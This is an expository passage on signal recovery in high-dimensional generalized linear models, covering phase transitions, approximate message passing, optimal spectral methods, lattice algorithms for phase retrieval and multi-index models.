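The second-moment bound is not always tight. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved an exact formula for the smallest possible error. Physicists had used the replica method to conjecture special cases of this formula decades earlier.

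To state the formula, split the projection into a known part and an unknown part,

$$z=\sqrt q\,g_0+\sqrt{1-q}\,g_1,$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are independent standard normal variables. An estimate with squared overlap $q$ gives us this kind of partial knowledge about every sample. Let $I(q)$ be the mutual information between the label and $g_0$. When the signal is a random direction, the formula says to maximize

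$$\Phi_\delta(q)=\delta\,I(q)+\tfrac12\big[q+\log(1-q)\big],\qquad 0\le q<1 .$$

The first term grows with $q$ because a better estimate explains more of the labels. The second term is negative and measures how rare directions with squared overlap $q$ are. The global maximizer $q^*$ is the largest squared overlap that any estimator can reach. Weak recovery is possible when $q^*>0$, so $\delta_{\text{IT}}$ is the sample ratio at which $q^*$ becomes positive.

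For even channels and small $q$, $I(q)\approx q^2/(4\delta_{\text{alg}})$, while the second term is about $-q^2/4$. Hence

$$\Phi_\delta(q)\approx\frac{q^2}{4}\Big(\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\text{alg}}}-1\Big).$$

Zero is a local maximum of $\Phi_\delta$ when $\delta<\delta_{\text{alg}}$ but not when $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$. This again shows that $\delta_{\text{IT}}\le\delta_{\text{alg}}$. The inequality is strict when a second, higher maximum appears far from zero while zero is still a local maximum.

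### A channel with no spectral threshold

Mondelli and Montanari construct a channel for which the two thresholds are as far apart as possible. Let

$$H(a)=\mathbb E\big[\tanh^2(az)\,(z^2-1)\big].$$

This function is zero at $a=0$, positive for $a>0$, and returns to zero as $a\to\infty$. It therefore takes some value twice, at $a_1<a_2$. The label is positive with probability

$$\tanh^2(a_2z)-\tanh^2(a_1z)$$

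and negative otherwise, and its exact size carries no information. A positive label makes a moderate $|z|$ more likely, since the probability is zero at $z=0$ and vanishes again for large $|z|$. Because $H(a_1)=H(a_2)$, the inputs with positive labels have mean square exactly 1 along the signal, as do those with negative labels. So $m(y)=0$ for both, and $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ is infinite. The label still depends on $|z|$, however, and Mondelli and Montanari note that Barbier and colleagues' formula gives a finite $\delta_{\text{IT}}$.

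The construction also works with other functions in place of $\tanh^2$. A step function is easy to evaluate, with label 1 when $0.5<|z|<1.61$ and 0 otherwise. The inputs with label 1 have mean square 1 along the signal, as they do in every other direction, but along the signal they have no values near 0 or in the tails. For this channel the second-moment bound is about 2.6 samples per dimension, and maximizing $\Phi_\delta$ gives $\delta_{\text{IT}}\approx3.1$. At that ratio the best possible overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.98. An exhaustive search would find the signal almost exactly, but a weighted covariance matrix does not reveal it at any fixed sample ratio.

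### Approximate message passing

A natural candidate for a better fast algorithm is approximate message passing (AMP), which uses the full channel and not just $m(y)$. It keeps two vectors: an estimate $v^t$ of the signal, and a vector $u^t$ with one entry per sample, from which it guesses that sample's projection. Let $A$ be the matrix with rows $x_i/\sqrt d$. One iteration is

$$v^{t+1}=A^\top h_t(u^t,y)-b_t\,v^t,\qquad u^{t+1}=Av^{t+1}-h_t(u^t,y),$$

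where $h_t$ acts on each sample separately:

$$h_t(u,y)=\frac{\mathbb E[z\mid u,y]-\mathbb E[z\mid u]}{\operatorname{Var}[z\mid u]} .$$

This is how much the label changes the current guess of the projection, relative to the uncertainty in that guess. In phase retrieval, the label gives the projection's size, $\sqrt y$, and the current estimate gives a tentative sign. A hyperbolic tangent shrinks their product towards zero when the sign is uncertain.

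The two subtracted terms are Onsager corrections, which also come from the physics of disordered materials. AMP uses the same inputs in every iteration, so each sample's contribution to $v^{t+1}$ would return as an echo in the next guess about that same sample. The corrections cancel this echo. After any fixed number of iterations, the estimate then behaves like the signal plus fresh Gaussian noise,

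$$v^t\approx\mu_t\,\sqrt d\,w+\sqrt{\mu_t}\,g,\qquad g\sim N(0,I_d),$$

and a single number, $\mu_t$, describes its quality. The squared overlap is $q_t=\mu_t/(1+\mu_t)$. A recursion called state evolution gives the next value:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\delta\,J(q_t),\qquad J(q)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[g_1\mid y,g_0]^2\big]}{1-q} .$$

$J$ measures how informative the label is about the unknown part of the projection. Since $J$ is twice the derivative of $I$, the fixed points of state evolution are exactly the points where $\Phi_\delta$ has zero slope. AMP in effect climbs $\Phi_\delta$ from its starting point to the nearest maximum.

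Suppose we start with no information, $q_0=0$. Then $J(0)=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[z\mid y]^2\big]$, which is the quantity $\kappa$ that determines how well a weighted average of the inputs works. If $\kappa>0$, one iteration does as well as the best weighted average, and later iterations do better.

For even channels $J(0)=0$, so zero overlap is a fixed point. To find out whether it is stable, suppose that we know a small part $\sqrt q\,g_0$ of the projection. This tilts the distribution of $z$ by the factor $e^{\sqrt q\,g_0z}$. Before we see the label, the tilt gives $z$ a mean of $\sqrt q\,g_0$. Given the label, the mean is $\sqrt q\,g_0\,\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$. The difference is $\sqrt q\,g_0\,m(y)$, so $J(q)\approx q\,\mathbb E[m(y)^2]$ and

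$$\mu_{t+1}\approx\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\text{alg}}}\,\mu_t .$$

A small overlap grows if $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$ and shrinks to zero if $\delta<\delta_{\text{alg}}$. So although AMP uses the whole channel, only $m(y)$ matters when the overlap is small. Mondelli and Montanari prove that below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, AMP loses its overlap even if it starts with a small positive one. A run that starts with a large overlap can keep it if $\Phi_\delta$ has another maximum nearby, as in the window example, but finding such a start is the problem we wanted to solve.

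### From AMP to the optimal spectral matrix

Near zero overlap, AMP is a linear iteration. There $h_t(u,y)\approx m(y)\,u$, and the correction $b_tv^t$ disappears because $m$ averages to zero. With $M$ the diagonal matrix of the values $m(y_i)$,

$$v^{t+1}\approx A^\top Mu^t,\qquad u^t\approx Av^t-Mu^{t-1} .$$

Now look for a solution in which every iteration multiplies both vectors by the same factor $\gamma$. The second equation gives $u=\gamma(\gamma I+M)^{-1}Av$, and substituting this into the first leaves

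$$v=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{m(y_i)}{\gamma+m(y_i)}\,x_ix_i^\top\,v .$$

So $v$ is an eigenvector of a weighted covariance matrix with preprocessing function $T(y)=m(y)/(\gamma+m(y))$.

For $\gamma=1$, which describes an equilibrium of the linear iteration, this is $T^*=m/(1+m)$, the function that maximizes the overlap. For $\gamma=\sqrt{\delta/\delta_{\text{alg}}}$, it is the function that Mondelli and Montanari used to reach the threshold. If run for long enough, the linear iteration converges to the solution with the largest growth factor, $\gamma=\delta/\delta_{\text{alg}}$. That solution also has the optimal threshold, but its overlap is smaller than that of $T^*$. For the one-bit label at $\delta=2$, the squared overlaps are 0.39 and 0.47, respectively.

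Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) pointed out this discrepancy in *Construction of optimal spectral methods in phase retrieval*. Earlier work had used the principal eigenvector of the linearized iteration, but the better estimate is the eigenvector of an eigenvalue inside the bulk of the same matrix, where there would be no reason to look without the theory.

They also derive $T^*$ in a second way, from a free energy, which is a function of the candidate estimate whose global minimum is the best possible estimate. For even channels, the estimate zero is always a stationary point. The Hessian there is, up to a constant factor, the identity minus the weighted covariance matrix in the last equation with $\gamma=1$, so its direction of lowest curvature is the top eigenvector for $T^*$. This derivation does not assume that the spectral matrix is a weighted covariance matrix. Maillard and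 colleagues conjecture that the result is optimal among all spectral methods, including those with matrices of another form. Krzakala and colleagues derive the optimal matrix in both ways for labels that depend on several directions.

Maillard and colleagues also give practical reasons to prefer the spectral method to AMP. AMP is sensitive to violations of the model's assumptions, and such violations are common in real data. It also takes more computation than a spectral estimate.

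### Starting from a random guess

In an even channel, AMP needs a starting point that has some overlap with the signal. A random vector has overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is zero in the limit that state evolution describes, so the theory predicts that the overlap stays at zero. In practice this overlap can grow, but the number of iterations it needs increases with $\log d$, and the classical theory covers only a number of iterations that stays fixed as $d$ grows. Earlier analyses avoided this problem by starting AMP from a spectral estimate.

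*Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) closes this gap for noiseless phase retrieval. It proves that for every fixed $\delta>1/2$ except the exact-recovery threshold, AMP from a random Gaussian start reaches a constant overlap with the signal within order $\log n$ iterations, with probability tending to one.

Their proof follows the signal strength $\rho_t$, the size of the signal part of $v^t$ when the noise part has unit variance. At first

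$$\rho_{t+1}\approx\sqrt{2\delta}\,\rho_t+\varphi_t,$$

where $\varphi_t$ is random with variance about $5/d$. This random term is as large as $\rho_t$ itself, so chance decides whether the estimate ends up near $w$ or $-w$. For $\delta>1/2$ the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}$ exceeds 1 and amplifies whatever has accumulated. Once $|\rho_t|$ reaches about $n^{-1/4}$, the random term no longer matters and growth is exponential. After $|\rho_t|$ reaches a constant, the iterates follow ordinary state evolution.

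In 10,000 dimensions, the growth factor alone raises an overlap of 0.01 to about 0.3 in ten iterations at $\delta=1$ and in about seventy at $\delta=0.55$. During this growth, AMP approximately computes the optimal spectral estimate, as the linearization suggests.

A second threshold, at about $\delta=1.13$, determines whether AMP's overlap with the signal reaches 1. Between 1/2 and 1.13, state evolution has a positive fixed point, and the overlap settles there. Chen and colleagues show that AMP stays close to this value for about $n^{1/3}$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Above 1.13 this fixed point no longer exists, and AMP reaches any fixed accuracy within order $\log n$ iterations. The final overlap therefore jumps from about 0.92 to 1 at the threshold. Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues had put the same threshold at about 1.12.

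*From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) notes that the information-theoretic limit for full recovery is one sample per dimension. So with noiseless squared labels, no estimator can achieve weak recovery with fewer samples than AMP, but for full recovery AMP needs 1.13 samples per dimension, which is above the limit of 1.

### Is the spectral threshold a limit for all fast algorithms?

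Mondelli and Montanari found it striking that very different calculations for eigenvalues and AMP give the same threshold. They suggest a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm works below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$. This is already proved for phase retrieval and the one-bit label, since no estimator works below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ in those cases. The conjecture matters for channels with $\delta_{\text{IT}}<\delta_{\text{alg}}$.

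The evidence consists of results about particular classes of algorithms. Methods that use eigenvectors of weighted covariance matrices fail below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, and so does AMP. Defilippis and colleagues cite results showing that AMP is optimal among first-order methods, which alternate between multiplying by the data matrix and applying simple functions to each entry. Gradient descent with a fixed number of iterations belongs to this class. Damian and colleagues' lower bounds cover other classes, mainly for channels where $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ is infinite.

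Maillard and colleagues offer a heuristic reason why the limit might hold more widely. An algorithm without prior information starts at the uninformative point of the free energy, and if that point is stable, the free energy near it gives no information about where the signal lies. This argument is persuasive for algorithms that improve an estimate in small steps, but it does not cover algorithms that use an exact algebraic property of the data.

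A proof of the conjecture for all polynomial-time algorithms is a long way off, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find the direction that best explains the labels.

Some algebraic algorithms need fewer samples than AMP. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices, to solve noiseless phase retrieval exactly from $d+1$ samples. That is just over one sample per dimension, compared with 1.13 for AMP.

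We can see why $d+1$ samples are enough from a short calculation. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so we can compute numbers $c_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_ic_ix_i=0$. Taking the inner product with the signal gives $\sum_ic_iz_i=0$. Since $z_i=\pm\sqrt{y_i}$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}\varepsilon_i\,\big(c_i\sqrt{y_i}\big)=0,\qquad \varepsilon_i\in\{-1,1\}.$$

We know the numbers in parentheses and need the signs. There are $2^{d+1}$ sign patterns, too many to try, but the signs are the coefficients of an integer relation among these numbers, and LLL can find such relations in polynomial time. Once we know the signs, we can recover the signal by solving a linear system.

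The method depends on extreme precision. LLL is only guaranteed to find a relation whose coefficients are at most exponentially larger than the smallest possible ones, so the true relation must be distinguishable from all other combinations with exponentially large integer coefficients. There are so many of these combinations that some come extremely close to zero by chance. A small error in the labels moves the true sum slightly away from zero, and these false relations then fit equally well.

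For the related label $\cos(2\pi\gamma z)$ with a frequency $\gamma$, the paper's guarantee allows noise only up to about $\exp(-d^3)$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With $d=100$, this requires labels correct to more than 400,000 decimal places, so ordinary rounding on a computer adds far too much noise for the guarantee to apply.

The cosine label also shows that the conjecture cannot hold literally for noiseless channels. For $y=\cos(2\pi z)$, each label is compatible with many widely spaced values of $z$, and $m(y)$ is tiny, so the formula for $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ gives about $4.5\times10^{13}$ samples per dimension. The lattice method needs just over one. But Mondelli and Montanari's analysis of AMP assumes that the label's distribution varies smoothly with the projection, which rules out noiseless labels. Lattice methods do not contradict the conjecture for channels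 with a fixed amount of noise.

### When heavy noise widens the gap

The window example needs a precise cancellation, so one might think that large gaps between $\delta_{\text{IT}}$ and $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ occur only in contrived channels. Defilippis and colleagues show that noise creates them in ordinary ones. They study labels

$$y=\sqrt\lambda\,\sigma(z)+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,1),$$

where $\sigma$ is even and $\lambda$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Their noise sensitivity exponent $\beta_*$ is the smallest positive integer $\beta$ for which

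$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)^\beta\,(z^2-1)\big]\neq0 .$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the threshold $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ provably grows like $\lambda^{-\beta_*}$, while $\delta_{\text{IT}}$ grows only like $1/\lambda$. For $\beta_*\ge2$, the ratio $\delta_{\text{alg}}/\delta_{\text{IT}}$ therefore becomes arbitrarily large.

The exponent in $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ comes from expanding the Gaussian density of the noise in powers of $\sqrt\lambda$. The term of order $\lambda^{k/2}$ in $m(y)$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[\sigma^k(z^2-1)]$, so the first one that survives is $k=\beta_*$. Squaring and averaging gives

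$$\delta_{\text{alg}}\approx\frac{\beta_*!}{\lambda^{\beta_*}\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma^{\beta_*}(z^2-1)\big]^2} .$$

When $\beta_*=1$, $\sigma$ is correlated with $z^2$, positively or negatively, so the noisy label itself is a useful weight. When $\beta_*=2$, this correlation is zero, and a spectral method has to use the square of the label, which reflects $\sigma^2$. Squaring a label that is mostly noise leaves a much weaker signal. An exhaustive search avoids this problem because it compares the labels with the whole curve $\sigma(\langle v,x_i\rangle)$ for each candidate $v$. Its gain per sample is proportional to $\lambda$ whatever the shape of $\sigma$.

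Compare a quadratic and a quartic function, both scaled to have variance 1. For the quadratic, $\sigma=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta_*=1$. For the quartic, $\sigma=(z^4-6z^2+3)/\sqrt{24}$, which is uncorrelated with $z^2$, and $\beta_*=2$. The leading terms of the formulas give:

| Function | $\delta_{\text{IT}}$ | $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ | Both at $\lambda=10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $1/(2\lambda)$ | $1/(2\lambda)$ | 5,000 and 5,000 |
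| Quartic | $2.0/\lambda$ | $1/(32\lambda^2)$ | 20,000 and about 3 million |

With heavy noise, the quartic function needs about four times as many samples as the quadratic one if computing time is unlimited, but about 600 times as many with AMP or a spectral method.

Exponents above 2 are unusual. Defilippis and colleagues show that polynomials of degree below 20 have an exponent of at most 2, and they construct functions with exponents 3 and 4. An infinite exponent corresponds to the finely tuned functions for which $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ is infinite even without noise. An exponent of 2 is common because most even functions that have no correlation with $z^2$ have this exponent.

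The lower bound on sample size in this result applies to AMP, so extending the gap to every fast algorithm depends on the conjecture. Lattice methods don't work here because the labels are far too noisy. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) find that when labels depend on several directions of unequal strength, the same exponent controls how many samples are needed to detect the weaker ones.

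## How good is the spectral estimate just above the threshold?

Above $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ the overlap is positive, but it may be small, and the eigenvector may take a long time to compute. Both depend on how the curves $\varphi$ and $\psi$ move apart as we add samples, so we expand them around the threshold. Let

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta-\delta_{\text{alg}}}{\delta_{\text{alg}}}$$

be the relative excess of samples. We use the preprocessing function of Mondelli and Montanari, $T=cm/(1+cm)$ with $c=\sqrt{\delta_{\text{alg}}/\delta}$, for which $\bar\lambda=1$ and $U=cm$. The bulk then ends exactly at $\psi(1)=1/\delta$, because $m$ averages to zero.

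At $\lambda=1$ the curve $\varphi$ lies above $\psi$ by

$$\varphi(1)-\psi(1)=\frac1{\sqrt{\delta\,\delta_{\text{alg}}}}-\frac1\delta\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{2\delta_{\text{alg}}} .$$

To find where they cross, we need their shapes near this point. The curve $\psi$ has its minimum there, with second derivative $2\,\mathbb E[U^2(1+U)]$, while $\varphi$ has slope $-\mathbb E[U^2z^2]=-\mathbb E[U^2(1+m)]$. Close to the threshold $U\approx m$, so a single number determines both:

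$$\psi''(1)\approx\frac{2k}{\delta_{\text{alg}}},\qquad \varphi'(1)\approx-\frac{k}{\delta_{\text{alg}}},\qquad k=\frac{\mathbb E[m^2(1+m)]}{\mathbb E[m^2]}=1+\frac{\mathbb E[m^3]}{\mathbb E[m^2]} .$$

The curves therefore cross at $\lambda\approx1+\varepsilon/(2k)$. Putting this into the formulas for the overlap and the outlier gives

$$\text{overlap}^2\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{k},\qquad \frac{\text{outlier}-\text{edge}}{\text{edge}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k} .$$

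As in the spiked covariance model, the squared overlap grows linearly and the gap quadratically. The function $T^*$, which maximizes the overlap, has the same first-order behaviour, because expanding its equation $f(\beta)=1/\delta$ for large $\beta$ again gives $1/\beta\approx\varepsilon/k$.

Since $1+m=\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$, the constant $k$ is an average of $z^2$ with each sample weighted by $m^2$. When most of the information comes from samples with large projections, $k$ is large and the overlap rises slowly. In phase retrieval, for example, $k=\mathbb E[(z^2-1)^2z^2]/2=5$, while for the one-bit label that records whether $|z|>1$, $k$ is about 1.82. With 10% more samples than the threshold, the squared overlap is therefore about 0.02 in phase retrieval and about 0.055 with the one-bit label.

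Solving the full equations for phase retrieval shows how far the approximation can be trusted:

| $\delta$ | $\varepsilon/5$ | Squared overlap | $\varepsilon^2/20$ | Gap relative to edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.05% | 0.048% |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.206 | 5% | 3.7% |

Even at twice the threshold, the linear formula for the squared overlap is off by 3%. The overlap itself is 0.20 at $\delta=0.6$ and 0.45 at $\delta=1$. The best possible preprocessing raises these values to 0.21 and 0.48.

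In finite dimension there is again a critical window, in which fluctuations at the edge of the spectrum hide the outlier. With $d=8000$, for example, the relative scale of these fluctuations, $d^{-2/3}$, is 0.0025, about the same as the predicted gap of 0.0019 between the outlier and the edge at $\delta=0.6$. A plot of average overlap against $\delta$ therefore rises smoothly through the threshold. A single data set at $\delta=0.6$ may show no clear outlier, even though the limiting overlap is 0.2.

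### The cost of computing the eigenvector

Each step of power iteration multiplies the component along the top eigenvector by the outlier eigenvalue and the competing components by at most about the bulk edge. Their ratio therefore grows by a factor of $e$ in about the reciprocal of the relative gap, which is $4k/\varepsilon^2$ steps near the threshold. For phase retrieval this is about 530 steps at $\delta=0.6$ and 27 at $\delta=1$.

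The shift that the negative weights require slows convergence further. At $\delta=0.6$ the bulk extends from about $-29$ to $1.67$, so we must add about 14 times the identity. The gap is then tiny compared with the shifted eigenvalues, and reducing the error by a factor of $e$ takes about 5,000 steps. At $\delta=1$ the bulk starts at about $-5.4$, so a shift of 3 is enough and the same reduction takes about 110 steps. The Lanczos method, which combines all earlier iterates instead of keeping only the last, reduces these step counts to roughly their square roots.

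Approximate message passing (AMP) can also save time. Chen and colleagues found that small overlaps grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2\delta}$ per iteration, so growth by a factor of $e$ takes 11 iterations at $\delta=0.6$ and 3 at $\delta=1$. Near the threshold, the number of iterations grows as $2/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each iteration multiplies once by the data matrix and once by its transpose, like a step of power iteration, so fewer iterations mean less computation. AMP needs fewer because its correction terms give the iteration a memory of its previous step.

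### Refining the estimate

An overlap of 0.2 is rarely the final goal. Mondelli and Montanari describe the spectral method as the first round of a two-round algorithm, in which AMP or gradient descent improves the estimate. They point out that a poor preprocessing function limits the whole procedure, because the second round needs an initial estimate with some overlap with the signal.

In phase retrieval, state evolution for AMP leads to the same fixed point from any positive initial overlap. The squared overlap at this fixed point is about 0.052 at $\delta=0.6$ and 0.48 at $\delta=1$, compared with 0.042 and 0.23 for the best spectral estimate. AMP more than doubles the squared overlap at $\delta=1$ but increases it only slightly near the threshold.

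This is true of every even channel. When the squared overlap $q$ is small, the mutual information in the formula for the optimal error expands as

$$I(q)\approx\frac{q^2}{4}\,\mathbb E[m^2]-\frac{q^3}{6}\,\mathbb E[m^3] .$$

Setting the slope of $\Phi_\delta$ to zero then gives $q\approx\varepsilon/k$, the same first-order result as for the spectral estimate. Information in the channel beyond $m(y)$ enters $I(q)$ only at order $q^4$, so AMP can use it only once the overlap is no longer small.

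### Using the same data twice

The theory behind AMP assumes a starting point that is independent of the inputs, but a spectral estimate depends on every input. State evolution treats the error of the current estimate as fresh Gaussian noise, whereas the error of an eigenvector is correlated with the matrix that multiplies the eigenvector in the next iteration.

We could avoid the problem by splitting the data and using one half for each stage, but near a threshold this can leave too few samples for the spectral stage. In phase retrieval with one sample per dimension, each half has $\delta=1/2$, where the spectral estimate has no overlap with the signal.

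Mondelli and Venkataramanan (2020), in *Approximate Message Passing with Spectral Initialization for Generalized Linear Models*, proved that splitting is unnecessary. They compare the real algorithm with an artificial one that nobody could run, because it starts from a mixture of the true signal and independent Gaussian noise. This start does satisfy the assumption of independence, so standard state evolution applies to the whole artificial run, which has two phases:

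- For the first $T$ iterations, AMP uses linear functions with the weights $T_s(y)/(\lambda-T_s(y))$, where $T_s$ is the spectral preprocessing function and $\lambda$ is the crossing point of $\varphi$ and $\psi$. These iterations amount to a power method. As $T$ grows, they approach the spectral estimate and forget where they started.
- From then on, the artificial algorithm uses the same functions as the real one. Since both are now at nearly the same point, they stay close for any fixed number of further iterations.

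The real algorithm therefore also obeys state evolution, starting from the overlap of the spectral estimate. The only modification needed is to include the spectral weights in the first iteration's Onsager correction, which cancels the effect of the starting point's dependence on the data.

Mondelli and Venkataramanan simulated noiseless phase retrieval in 8000 dimensions, with 50 repetitions. The results agreed well with these predictions, both for the spectral estimate and for the result after AMP. They also tried signals in which each entry is $1$ or $-1$. A version of AMP that used this fact recovered the signal from fewer samples than one that ignored it.

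### Gradient descent from a spectral start

Gradient descent is simpler and more common than AMP, but its path is harder to describe. Like AMP, it uses the same inputs at every step, but it has no correction terms to cancel the echoes. Chen and Shen derive exact equations for this path when gradient descent starts from a spectral estimate and $n$ is proportional to $d$. The equations give the joint distribution of a coordinate of the signal and the same coordinate of every iterate up to a fixed time. They contain response functions, which measure how a small change at one step affects later ones, and extra terms for the dependence of the starting point on the data. To prove the equations, Chen and Shen rewrite gradient descent as a form of AMP that uses all its earlier iterates, and extend the two-phase argument to it.

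To extend the description from finitely many steps to the algorithm's end point, Chen and Shen assume that after a constant number of steps the iterates enter and never leave a region where the curvature of the loss in every direction lies between two positive constants. The solution of the equations then converges exponentially fast, the influence of the spectral start vanishes, and a smaller set of fixed-point equations gives the distribution of the end point. This is especially useful with noisy labels, where the minimum of the loss differs from the signal and we want to know by how much.

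They verify the assumption for noiseless phase retrieval with a squared loss that leaves out samples with very large labels or predictions. The result requires enough samples per dimension for a well-behaved region to exist around the signal, and a spectral estimate good enough for gradient descent to reach that region. It therefore does not settle whether gradient descent succeeds just above $\delta=1/2$, where the overlap is small. When both conditions hold, gradient descent from a spectral start reaches the region in a number of steps that does not grow with the dimension, whereas in known results a random start takes order $\log n$ steps.

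### Combining the average with the eigenvector

If the channel is not even, we have two estimates: the weighted average of the inputs, which works at every sample ratio, and the top eigenvector, which works above its threshold. Mondelli and colleagues found the best way to combine them.

Scale both estimates to length one, and let $\rho_L$ be the overlap of the average with the signal, $\rho_s$ that of the eigenvector, and $r$ the inner product of the two estimates. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but comparing it with the average tells us which sign to choose. The sum of $\theta$ times the average and the eigenvector has overlap

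$$\frac{\theta\rho_L+\rho_s}{\sqrt{1+\theta^2+2\theta r}},$$

which is largest at $\theta=(\rho_L-r\rho_s)/(\rho_s-r\rho_L)$. We can write the maximum as

$$\text{overlap}^2=\rho_L^2+\frac{(\rho_s-r\rho_L)^2}{1-r^2} .$$

The last term is the gain over the average alone, and it depends on how correlated the errors of the two estimates are. For instance, if both overlaps are 0.5 and the errors are uncorrelated, then $r=0.25$ and the combination has overlap 0.63. If instead $r=\rho_s/\rho_L$, including the eigenvector gives no gain.

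The hard part is calculating $r$ in the limit, because both estimates use the same data. Mondelli and colleagues construct an AMP algorithm whose first iterate is the weighted average and whose later iterates approach the top eigenvector. State evolution then describes both estimates jointly. The later two-phase proof for spectral starts builds on this construction.

For labels $y=0.3z+z^2$ plus noise of variance 0.2, the combination's overlap was up to about 30% larger than the better single estimate's, with the largest gain near $\delta=8$. Simulations in 2000 dimensions matched the formulas. This label suits the method because it has only a linear and a quadratic part. The gain was smaller for other labels. The experiments used the raw labels for the average and labels capped at 3.5 for the eigenvector, so they do not show how much the combination would gain with the best preprocessing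 functions.

Below the spectral threshold, the best combination is the average alone, at least for a signal with no known structure. Just above the threshold, both $\rho_s$ and $r$ grow like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the gain in squared overlap grows from zero in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

In simulations with 250 dimensions, gradient descent from either estimate alone needed hundreds of steps to reach the overlap that their combination had at the start. *Precise Asymptotics for Spectral Methods in Mixed Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the method to data that mix two signals, where the best combination for each signal is again linear in the two estimates.

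### A test on diffraction patterns

All these results rely on Gaussian inputs. In Mondelli and Montanari's photograph experiment, better preprocessing reduced the measurements per pixel from twelve to four, which is evidence that the advantage carries over to other inputs.

The inputs in this experiment simulate measurements from an optical instrument. A mask multiplies each pixel by a random choice of $1$, $-1$, $i$ or $-i$, and a detector records the intensities of the Fourier transform. Using $\delta$ different masks gives $\delta$ measurements per pixel. This design has only one random symbol per measurement, whereas a Gaussian input has $d$ random coordinates. The structure also makes the method practical, because the fast Fourier transform replaces multiplication by a huge matrix.

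The comparison of four with twelve reflects spectral methods as of 2018 and concerns only the starting estimate. Two years later, Mondelli and Venkataramanan added AMP as a second stage and fully recovered an image of $820\times1280$ pixels from 2.4 measurements per pixel. They obtained fractional ratios by discarding a random part of the measurements, and they allowed the power iteration for the starting estimate up to 100,000 steps. The ratio of 2.4 is not far from the threshold of about 2.027 for perfect recovery by AMP with complex Gaussian inputs, although their theorem does not cover diffraction patterns.

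## What changes when labels depend on several hidden directions?

Even a small neural network combines several projections of its input. In a multi-index model the label depends on a fixed number $k$ of projections. Let $W$ be a $d\times k$ matrix whose columns $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are perpendicular signals of length one. Then

$$z_i=W^\top x_i\in\mathbb R^k,\qquad y_i\sim p(\,\cdot\mid z_i),$$

and the $k$ coordinates of $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables.

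Rotating the signals within their span and adjusting the channel to match leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the natural target is the subspace they span. Krzakala and colleagues measure an estimate $\hat W$ by the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace, $\|W^\top\hat W\|_F^2/\|\hat W\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Weak recovery means this share stays above a positive constant as $d$ grows.

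Positive overlap with one of the $k$ directions is enough to satisfy this definition. A stricter version requires positive overlap with every direction in the subspace. The stricter version can need many more samples, because the number needed may vary greatly between directions.

### Easy and hard directions

With one signal, a weighted average of the inputs works if $\mathbb E[z\mid y]$ is not always zero. With several signals, the average may reveal some directions and miss others. Montanari and Wang call a subspace $U$ of $\mathbb R^k$ hard if

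$$\mathbb E\big[P_Uz\mid y,\,P_U^\perp z\big]=0,$$

where $P_Uz$ is the part of $z$ in $U$ and $P_U^\perp z$ is the rest. So even if we knew the label and all the remaining coordinates exactly, the conditional mean of the coordinates in $U$ would be zero. The largest such subspace is the hard subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it are easy. The word has nothing to do with computational complexity here. Fast algorithms can find many hard directions once there are enough samples.

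Take any function of two projections that is symmetric, $h(z_1,z_2)=h(z_2,z_1)$, and change to the coordinates

$$s=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad t=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Swapping $z_1$ and $z_2$ leaves $s$ and the label unchanged but reverses the sign of $t$. Given $y$ and $s$, the values $t$ and $-t$ are therefore equally likely, so the difference direction is hard. For a generic symmetric function, $\mathbb E[s\mid y]$ is not zero, so the sum direction is easy. But the sum direction is also hard for the product $z_1z_2=(s^2-t^2)/2$, because the product is even in both $s$ and $t$.

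Suppose $y=\mathrm{sign}(z_1)+\mathrm{sign}(z_2)$, and let $s=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $t=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. When $y=2$, the mean of $s$ is $2/\sqrt\pi\approx1.13$, so a weighted average finds the sum direction at every $\delta>0$. The mean of $t$ is zero for every label, but the mean of $t^2$ depends on the label. It is $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$ when the signs agree, because the projections then tend to be similar, and $1+2/\pi\approx1.64$ when they disagree. Treating $t$ as the projection in a single-index model gives a threshold of $1/(2/\pi)^2=\pi^2/4\approx2.47$ for the difference direction.

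This calculation doesn't use what we know about $s$. The signs disagree exactly when $|t|>|s|$, so if we knew $s$, each sample would give a one-bit label for $t$ with a known cutoff that varies from sample to sample. Averaging the information from these labels over the distribution of $s$ lowers the threshold to about 1.43. Our estimate of $s$ is imperfect at any given sample ratio, so approximate message passing (AMP) starts to learn the difference at a threshold somewhere between 1.43 and 2.47.

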